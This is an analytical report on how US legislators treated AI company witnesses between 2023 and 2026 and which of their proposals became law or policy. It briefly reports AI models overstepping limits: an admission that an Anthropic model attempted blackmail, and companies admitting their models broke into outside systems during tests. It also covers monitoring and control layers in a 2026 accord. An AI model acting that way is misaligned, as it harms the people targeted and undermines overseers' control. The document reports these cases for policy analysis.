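Graham returned to Congress in 2026 to help lead a closed briefing. Someone who attended told CyberScoop that members of both parties wanted to preserve the American advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Members also asked whether the government was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and how the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had affected its use of the model.

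## How legislators treated the authority of company witnesses

Rachel Leach's 2026 study of the Blumenthal subcommittee's six AI oversight hearings comes closest to measuring how far legislators took companies at their word. Leach listed the 21 witnesses and the interests they represented, then looked for recurring ideas about AI in the testimony, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them by theme. She identified three ideas that, in her reading, company witnesses put forward and senators adopted. She illustrates these ideas with quotations but does not count how often they appear, so the study shows which ideas the two groups shared but not how common they were.

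### Who the senators heard

Leach writes that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants", but the hearings had 21 witnesses. The number of industry representatives on her own list depends on who counts as industry.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia only | 4 | 19% |
| Everyone Leach labels only as tech industry | 8 | 38% |
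| Also people with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also people she labels as formerly in the industry | 13 | 62% |

Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry is too strong. Industry has a majority only if people like Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who wanted stricter rules than most companies did, are counted as part of it. The highest count of industry witnesses includes two people who came to criticise OpenAI. More strikingly, none of the 21 witnesses on her list worked for the federal government.

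Federal officials are normally the most common witnesses in Congress. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, sorts 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types by employer. Federal officials made up 25 per cent, corporations 8.9 per cent, and universities and think tanks 8.5 per cent. Six hearings about one industry are bound to draw more company witnesses than average, but the subcommittee could have called someone from NIST, the agency whose AI measurement work Amodei wanted Congress to fund.

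Officials matter as witnesses because they usually give more analytical testimony. Ban and colleagues measured this by counting words with any of 134 stems, such as those of "percent", "data" and "estimate", in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was modest, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The measure also doesn't show whether a statement is true. The list includes "risk", "test" and "technology", so an AI executive could score well with a forecast that nobody outside the company could check.

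House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations when a hearing had no bill attached, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups when it did. Ban and colleagues interpret this as committees learning about a subject before taking a position. Blumenthal's AI hearings were exploratory in this way, so the companies testified when members' views were least settled.

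Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, and a new Republican majority in the House ended the office's funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that in the two House committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses who were researchers then fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees. The House had also cut committee staff, who find and prepare witnesses. The estimate is rough because it is based on two committees, but it is plausible that a committee without experts of its own has trouble identifying good ones outside, whereas the head of a famous company is easy to find.

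### Three ideas that senators shared with companies

One of Leach's three ideas is that AI will bring enormous benefits. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At a hearing that July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Stuart Russell told the same hearing that AI matching human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but did not explain the figure.

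Leach is right that senators tended to drop the conditions witnesses attached to their claims, but this happened to warnings as well as promises. Blumenthal said in July that he thought all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio answered that it might take a few years or a couple of decades, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. The senators were not especially impressed by the benefits either. Blumenthal opened that hearing by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary". After Altman's hearing in May, the industry group Chamber of Progress complained in *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots* that lawmakers had noticed the risks but had "less vision" for what AI could improve.

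Leach also found senators accepting that nobody could stop AI's development. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the genie was out of the bottle, then Cory Booker saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker spoke in May 2023 and Dally in September, so Booker did not get the image from him. Blumenthal is a better example. In July he compared AI to a gold rush and said that a pause in development was not going to happen, although two witnesses at the hearing, Bengio and Russell, had signed the open letter asking for one. Leach goes too far in concluding that he had given up on slowing or meaningfully shaping the technology, since at the same hearing he listed licences, independent audits and legal limits on some uses among the rules he had in mind.

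Leach's third idea, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build technology that promotes American values, so restraining them would help rivals such as China. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach". Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values. Leach treats such statements as arguments for leaving companies alone, but they can also support regulation. She quotes Amy Klobuchar on the "American way of putting things in place", but in the printed record Klobuchar was asking for guardrails, so that the United States would not "just defer to the rest of the world".

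The study is better evidence of agreement than of influence. Senators had their own reasons to hope for cures and worry about China, and some spoke before the company witness who supposedly gave them the idea. Leach cites a stronger precedent by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 and found that technology executives presented privacy as a matter of users' own choices every time. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, came to share that view.

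Leach also thinks that the abilities companies promised are hype and that AI models only copy what people have made. Her findings about the hearings don't depend on this view, and later results count against it. By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. At one of the hearings she studied, a former OpenAI researcher had already testified that the company's newest model had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing contest to winning a gold medal. Senators were right to take the companies' claims about capability seriously. Leach's other question, about who would benefit and who would be harmed, becomes more pressing if the technology works.

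### How members handled a company's word

The most trusting approach was to ask witnesses what the rules should be, as Kennedy did with Altman in May 2023 and Klobuchar did with Amodei that July. Klobuchar asked what rules would stop criminals from cloning a grandchild's voice to steal from a grandparent. Amodei said that he favoured stronger protections, but that such fraud was already illegal and that it was up to Congress to find the best measure. His answer was appropriate for a company executive, but it gave Klobuchar nothing she could write into a bill.

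Other members treated the witness as an interested party. In May 2025 Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its charter as it reorganised its business. According to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025), she began by complaining that five minutes "will not suffice" and promised written questions. The public can learn who might profit from questions like hers, or Hawley's about Google's stake in Anthropic, but not whether the witness is right, because people with money at stake are often right.

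A chair can seat an independent expert next to the company witness, as Senator Blumenthal did with Woodrow Hartzog in September 2023. This works only if someone gets the witnesses to debate each other, but at that hearing no senator pressed Microsoft's Brad Smith on the bans Hartzog wanted.

In Ottawa, Jean-Denis Garon asked the companies for a written list of laws to change. A written request is harder to evade than a spoken question, and members can compare the companies' answers. But it also gives company lawyers time to make the answers as bland as possible, as Altman's written replies to the Senate showed.

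A committee that writes a report can reject what it has heard, as the House of Lords committee did with fears that AI threatens human survival. Its judgement may be wrong, but it had to state that judgement and give reasons, whereas a senator who doubted Amodei's forecast could move on to the next question.

### Party, chamber and subject

Party affected what members wanted to hear. The best count for 2023 comes from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group with a stake in the debate, which used an AI model to sort the topics of 28 congressional hearings on AI. Its *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) reported that Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats discrimination, misinformation and labour. The group also reported that Congress began the year talking about a new federal agency and ended it looking at specific harms,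 which it presented as progress. Enthusiasm for an agency did fade, but Blumenthal and Hawley published their plan for a licensing body as late as that September.

Legislators split the same way in May 2025. Tech Policy Press reported that the executives asked for a hands-off approach and leading Republicans echoed them, while Klobuchar asked for "some rules of the road", according to her office. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, argues that partisanship and close competition for power shape the information legislators collect, and Cruz's panel of four companies and no critic fits that argument.

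Party was a poor guide to how hard members pushed company witnesses. Hawley, a Republican, was the companies' toughest questioner in 2023, and the two senators who asked for help with writing rules came from opposite parties. But *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, found that the parties treated researchers differently. Both tended to grandstand, making political statements instead of seeking information, especially on polarised issues. Republicans did so more and asked fewer analytical questions, particularly of university scholars. The study's transcripts stop in 2018, and little of this was visible when Bengio and Russell testified. If AI becomes as polarised as other subjects, though, committees will learn less from the independent experts they invite.

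Questioning time mattered more than which chamber held the hearing. House witnesses must fill in a disclosure form, though Responsible Statecraft found a loophole that lets experts avoid disclosing possible conflicts. The Senate still learned more from Anthropic about money than the House did. Only five senators attended the July 2023 hearing, and Blumenthal gave them seven minutes each and more than one turn. Hawley used his second turn to read out a *Wall Street Journal* report that contractors in Kenya had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Amodei replied that at least three quarters of the workers at Anthropic's own contractors were in the United States and Canada. A House member with a single five-minute turn would probably not have reached that subject.

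How much legislators deferred to company witnesses seems to have depended mostly on the subject. They pressed companies on things they had already done, such as Meta's use of Australians' posts, developers' use of copyrighted books and OpenAI's use of cheap labour. They had newspaper reports or complaints from the people affected to draw on. They rarely challenged forecasts, because they had no evidence to test them against. Raja Krishnamoorthi did press Anthropic's Jack Clark about models that might let someone die, but he was asking about an experiment the company had already described. There were too few hearings to fully separate the effect of the subject from that of the year or the people present, but legislators deferred most when the company was the only source of information.

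### The former insiders of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee tried to get around this by calling people who had worked inside the companies. Helen Toner had been on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until the upheaval of November 2023. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI that February, after three years researching how people can understand and control AI systems. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta.

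Hawley said that the executives who had testified previously "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", according to Tech Policy Press' transcript. He said the subcommittee would now start to test their promises. Blumenthal recalled Altman assuring him in his office that safeguards would prevent the dangers they were discussing.

Altman told senators in May 2023 that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release and brought in outside experts, according to Akin Gump (2023). Saunders told senators that OpenAI had done pioneering work on testing for dangerous abilities, but had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the team responsible for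 controlling future systems no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Toner responded to the argument that it was too early to regulate because the science was immature. In her view, companies making this argument were admitting that they did not know how their systems worked or how to make sure they were safe, then promising to be careful while profit and competition drove their decisions. She thought the immature science was a reason to start with basic measures, such as outside audits and more technical expertise in government. Her reply was better than anything senators had said to the executives, and it would have been useful to hear Altman answer it.

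But nobody from OpenAI was on the panel. Saunders could not speak about anything the company had fixed since he left, and Toner had been on the board that dismissed Altman, so she was hardly neutral about him. The former insiders contradicted the companies mainly about the companies' conduct and largely agreed with them about how fast AI was improving. Saunders thought AGI was plausible within three years. Toner said that many people inside the companies expected it in 10 or 20 years and some in one to three. Blumenthal had already settled on "one to three years" as the latest prediction before she spoke, and he evidently found short timelines persuasive regardless of who gave them.

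### For and against relying on company witnesses

The main argument for relying on company witnesses is that nobody else can answer some questions. Only a developer, for example, can describe a model it has not released. Public bodies also could not keep up with private investment. Russell told senators in July 2023 that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build AGI, which he put at roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for all of American science.

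Independent researchers can't easily fill the gap, because they need the companies' cooperation. Russell said he spent three years negotiating with a large social media platform for access to its data before the company backed out. An OECD official told him he was about the tenth person with the same story. Bengio argued that academics were still "a very good yardstick", since many have no commercial ties and all have a reputation to protect. Those are good reasons to put academics on the panel, but they don't give academics access to a company's test results.

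Some company testimony also deserves extra weight because it was inconvenient for the company. Amodei admitted that compulsory tests might slow AI development, and Clark admitted that an Anthropic model had attempted blackmail. Candour can help a company's reputation, but dismissing these admissions as sales talk would be odd.

A company chooses which facts to offer, and a selection of true facts can mislead. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmaking about new technology is especially prone to capture by the largest firms. A favourable rule benefits a few well-organised companies while its burden is spread thinly over everyone else, and regulators who lack expertise turn to the industry's experts for guidance. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to the general law on matters such as fraud, injury and contracts. Courts would still depend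 on outside expertise, since a judge hearing a case about a chatbot also needs someone to explain how it works. But a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to read them.

"Agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate," Blumenthal said in July 2023, and he wanted private lawsuits as a check. He was talking about a future agency, not his own subcommittee, which was relying on an unpublished Anthropic study that same afternoon. The Lords committee later raised the same concern about existing officials.

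The policy views of these witnesses deserve less deference than their technical knowledge. Altman knew a great deal about language models in both 2023 and 2025, yet he gave senators nearly opposite advice about government approval. He could tell them what a model was able to do, but whether to require a licence also depended on how much risk and delay the public should accept, which legislators are elected to decide.

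To improve the technical evidence, Saunders proposed that the government give employees of AI companies a clear point of contact and legal protection if they reported problems. A committee could then hear from a second source inside a company before its chief executive testified, without waiting for someone to resign.

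## Which proposals from the testimony became law or policy

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted any of the rules for frontier models that AI companies proposed in testimony between 2023 and 2025. Versions of several proposals appeared in an executive order, state laws and voluntary agreements, but most of these ideas were already circulating when executives mentioned them at hearings.

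### How to tell whether testimony influenced a rule

Four things would count as evidence that a witness influenced a rule: the idea was new when the witness proposed it; the rule's drafters credit the testimony; the rule repeats the witness's wording or an unusual detail, such as a number; and nothing earlier, such as an academic paper or a private negotiation, explains the rule just as well. The fact that a rule came after a hearing is not enough, because so many people were proposing AI rules in 2023 that almost any later law resembles somebody's testimony.

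Few proposals meet all four conditions, but some come close. For example, a House of Lords committee recommended making competition an explicit policy objective, citing Stability AI's witness and using nearly the same words.

The test can miss some influence. A famous executive can make an old idea respectable without adding anything to it, and drafters have little reason to acknowledge this influence. The test also cannot detect when a witness persuaded legislators to drop a rule.

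### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is the easiest proposal to trace because it contains a number. Developers estimate the computation used to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of word fragments in the training text. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments, this gives about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

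Researchers were discussing limits on training compute before Altman testified in May 2023. That March, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University published a method for checking whether developers were obeying rules on large training runs. In April, the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter calling for a pause, recommended regulating access to computing power. It also recommended compulsory outside audits, national AI agencies and liability for harm. These proposals covered much of what Altman and the senators discussed five weeks later. Altman had written in February that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

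When Senator Ossoff asked which models a law should cover, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, but he preferred one based on capabilities. He did not suggest a number. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a paper on regulating frontier AI that gave 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example of a compute threshold.

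President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the same number. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was much lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The order did not require companies to pass a test or wait for permission.

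The best argument for Altman's influence is that the order was structured much like his answer. It defined the models it covered by their dangerous capabilities, and used compute only until the Commerce Department worked out something better. The listed capabilities included helping non-experts make biological weapons, which Altman had mentioned to Ossoff and Amodei had stressed in July. The list did not include persuasion, Altman's other example.

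The case against it is much stronger. The idea was not new, the order does not mention the hearing, and Altman had not proposed a number. The July paper explains the figure better than his testimony does. The order would very probably have contained the same threshold if he had never answered Ossoff. At a generous estimate, his answer raised the chance of a threshold by a few percentage points. OpenAI may have contributed more through its employees' research and its private talks with the White House.

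President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As far as outsiders could estimate, no company had yet released a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though the order had also required companies to report planned training runs.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4 would probably have exceeded this threshold, but Altman had wanted licensing to apply only to much more capable systems, so his testimony does little to explain the EU's choice.

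SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, kept the computing threshold from Biden's 2023 order, although Altman had expected any such threshold to need lowering. The law covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, including computation spent improving the model after its initial training. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure.

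### Promises to test, and an institute to help

Altman and Amodei both asked Congress to require testing before release, but senators did not get the idea from them. Blumenthal said at the May 2023 hearing, before any witness had spoken, that companies "ought to be required to test their systems", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The White House was also already talking to the companies. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May, twelve days before the hearing.

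On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, publish information about their models' abilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments didn't set a standard that models had to meet in testing or a penalty for companies that broke their promises.

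The testing promise covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market. Altman had proposed the same scope for licensing. This match is better evidence of the testimony's influence than the compute threshold is, but it probably reflects what the companies were willing to accept in private, since they were negotiating directly with the officials who wrote the commitments.

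The executive order's drafters credited those negotiations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the order as having "built on" promises that 15 companies had made by then. The administration had a motive to present its own agreement as the foundation of its policy, but this is a written acknowledgement from the people responsible for the order, and nothing comparable links the order to Altman's or Amodei's testimony.

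Amodei's request for more government expertise had a clearer result. In July 2023 he asked the Senate to fund NIST so that it could develop better tests. That November, Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up inside NIST. The choice of agency matches Amodei's advice, but NIST was the obvious place for such an institute. It had released a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and Anthropic had published a proposal to expand NIST's AI work three months before Amodei testified. The British government was also already building its own testing team.

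The institute never had much power. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models, but no law required them to. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre continued to test models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the administration also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

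By August 2026 the same administration was offering companies a more formal arrangement. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the administration met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review a framework under which they could submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the government would protect their confidential information and intellectual property. This promise is narrower and more useful than the 2023 promise of "external testing", because 30 days gives testers time to find problems. But it is still voluntary, unlike the testing Amodei had requested.

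### What the companies did about SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a binding version of what the companies had requested in Washington. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

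In 2023, Altman had asked for tests, independent audits and a licence requirement. SB 1047 included the tests and audits but not the licence, and OpenAI opposed it. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that national security risks needed federal rules, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, and that he was asking companies to do what they had already promised.

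The national security argument has some merit, since federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that a state does not. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so waiting for federal rules meant having none. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researchers, wrote to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that it had been proposed. Altman could have defended the change by naming a provision that was worse than his own proposal, such as exposure to state lawsuits, but OpenAI's letter relied on general claims about growth and jurisdiction.

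In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 if Wiener made substantial changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, companies would choose their own safety measures, and the state could hold them liable if a catastrophe followed and those measures had been inadequate. Anthropic argued that safety practices were still developing quickly, so detailed rules might soon be wrong.

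That was a reasonable concern, but it was hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony a year earlier. He had called for tests that a model must pass before release, which is a form of enforcement before harm. He had also told the Senate that the science of measurement was in its infancy, but he still wanted Congress to act. In its letter, Anthropic gave more weight to the immature science and less to the deadline.

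Wiener accepted many of the changes in August. He removed the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred, and publicly credited Anthropic, while noting that it had not got everything it asked for. This clearly meets the test for influence, because the sponsor named the company and the amended text matched many of its requests. Anthropic made those requests in a letter to a state legislator, not in sworn testimony. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

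Meta and Google opposed SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases because a developer might be liable for what other people did with a model it no longer controlled. This was consistent with Meta's opposition to advance approval in London. But its witness there had favoured a duty to assess models before release and document the results, and the bill contained such a duty.

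Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's cost and compute could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was close to Altman's view that capabilities were a more accurate measure than compute. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, which resembled what Montgomery of IBM had told the Senate about regulating uses.

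### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on these ideas, and Newsom signed it that September.

The law's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

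SB 53 lets companies write their own safety standards, so it is much weaker than the system Altman described in 2023, in which companies would need a licence and models would have to pass set tests. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version. The law still makes voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Before SB 53, a company could drop a safety practice without announcing it, but now it must publish the change and explain it.

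Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules, but that development of powerful AI would continue whether or not Washington agreed on them. It also argued that the law would keep developers from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. The endorsement was consistent with what Amodei and Clark had asked of Congress that summer. The law would also require rivals to publish what Anthropic mostly published already.

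OpenAI campaigned less openly against SB 53 than it had against SB 1047. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not name the bill, it said California should treat a company as complying with state rules if it had a testing agreement with CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It again warned against a patchwork of state laws. The final text lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, which OpenAI welcomed as a path towards harmonisation. Meta called the law a positive step.

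The companies were more willing to accept SB 53 partly because it required less than SB 1047. SB 53 had no yearly audit, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. The companies' stated reasons changed less than the bill did, since in both years OpenAI said frontier safety was a federal matter and Anthropic preferred disclosure and consequences to detailed instructions.

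New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for a federal law. But the political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the State Assembly.

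Little in either state law came from testimony to Congress. The requirement to publish a safety framework came from the companies' own practice. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. California's advisers then recommended making disclosure a legal duty. Clark asked Congress for a transparency law in June 2025, but by then Wiener had been working on SB 53 for months.

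### The White House accord of September 2026

Independent audits came up again in September 2026, after several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the heads of Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

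The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

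In 2023, Altman asked for compulsory independent audits that would check models against standards set by an agency. The accord creates no legal duty, and its auditors assess controls that the company designed. Its four layers look more like accounting than like anything in the AI testimony. Large American companies already have internal financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. Accounting practice explains the layers more simply than a Senate hearing three years earlier does, and the recent hacking incidents better explain the timing.

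Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Their disagreement matters because an accord can be used as the basis for a law or as a reason not to pass one.

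A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### Proposals and outcomes

The table rates how strongly the evidence connects each outcome to what witnesses told a committee. Where the rating is weak, the company may still have influenced the outcome in other ways.

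| Proposal | Main witnesses | Outcome by December 2026 | Link to the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the most capable models | Altman, 2023; Smith of Microsoft, 2023 | In the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, but never a bill | Moderate: Blumenthal credited witnesses in general, but others had also proposed it |
| Compute threshold | Altman, 2023 | Biden's order (revoked), the EU AI Act, SB 53 | Weak: earlier proposals, and no number from Altman |
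| Testing before release | Altman and Amodei, 2023 | Voluntary commitments and voluntary government tests | Weak: the White House was negotiating separately |
| More testing expertise at NIST | Amodei, 2023 | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Weak to moderate: the agency matches, but the idea was older |
| Independent audits | Altman and Marcus, 2023 | Dropped from SB 53; voluntary in the 2026 accord | Weak: financial auditing is a closer model |
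| Published safety practices | Clark, 2025 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Weak: company practice and California's advisers came first |
| One light-touch federal framework | Altman and Smith, 2025 | The Senate removed the moratorium on state laws; no general federal law | Weak: Republicans already wanted pre-emption |
| Tighter chip controls | Amodei, 2023; Clark and Graham, 2025 | Mixed: the House passed a cloud bill, and Trump allowed H200 sales | Weak: the controls began in 2022 |

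The table omits the American bill most strongly linked to a hearing because no company proposed the idea. Hawley himself raised the idea of lawsuits at the May 2023 hearing, and he and Blumenthal cited that hearing when they introduced their Section 230 bill a month later.

### Federal law in late 2026

The Senate's main negotiation in 2026 came close to reviving the purpose of the licence Altman proposed. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, worked on a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan reported that it would give developers of the most advanced models a *duty of care*, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were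 also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

A power to block is weaker than a licence in one respect, because the government has to find the danger and intervene in time, whereas a licence requires the company to wait for permission. Who tests the models is therefore very important, and the negotiators had not agreed on this. Klobuchar said developers would have to work with government experts.

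Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks in mid-September. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The companies had reasons beyond safety to disagree. The draft would have overridden state laws, a change OpenAI had wanted for more than a year. Anthropic had endorsed one such law, SB 53, and would have lost it in exchange for a federal rule whose text nobody had published.

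Cruz cancelled one committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. At the end of September he told Everett and Gold that any vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

Republican leaders also resisted regulation. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The White House's legislative plan would create no new regulators and pre-empt state laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

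The House bill furthest from Johnson's view is probably the one by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In 2023 Brad Smith had proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls infrastructure, but SB 1047's shutdown requirement is a closer precedent. The Obernolte–Trahan bill also resembles California legislation. Roll Call describes it as requiring "large frontier developers" to publish "frontier AI frameworks" covering "catastrophic risk", all terms from SB 53. By the wording test, Wiener's law influenced that bill more than any witness did.

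Cantwell published a stricter plan in October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test them continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Companies would have to report safety incidents, including any in which a model improves itself unsafely without human instruction. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. Altman had told her in May 2025 that the country did not need NIST to set AI standards. Her plan has no legislative text yet, and her staff have left open whether violations would bring civil or criminal penalties.

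Members of Congress have also introduced several liability bills, but none has passed. In September 2025 Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. This is much closer than the Section 230 bill to the right to sue that Hawley described to Altman. Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill more favourable to companies in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish details about their models. Hawley's 2026 bill with Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents is also still pending.

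The most restrictive proposal was a bill that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Gary Marcus had told senators in 2023 that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level body, but no company witness had asked for a permanent ban. Amodei later said he would be open to a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China. He thought that unlikely, and preferred strong regulation in democracies and tighter chip controls (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

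Congress has passed narrower laws. The clearest example is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed banning such deepfakes in their 2023 framework. The Act does not regulate how anyone trains, tests or releases a frontier model.

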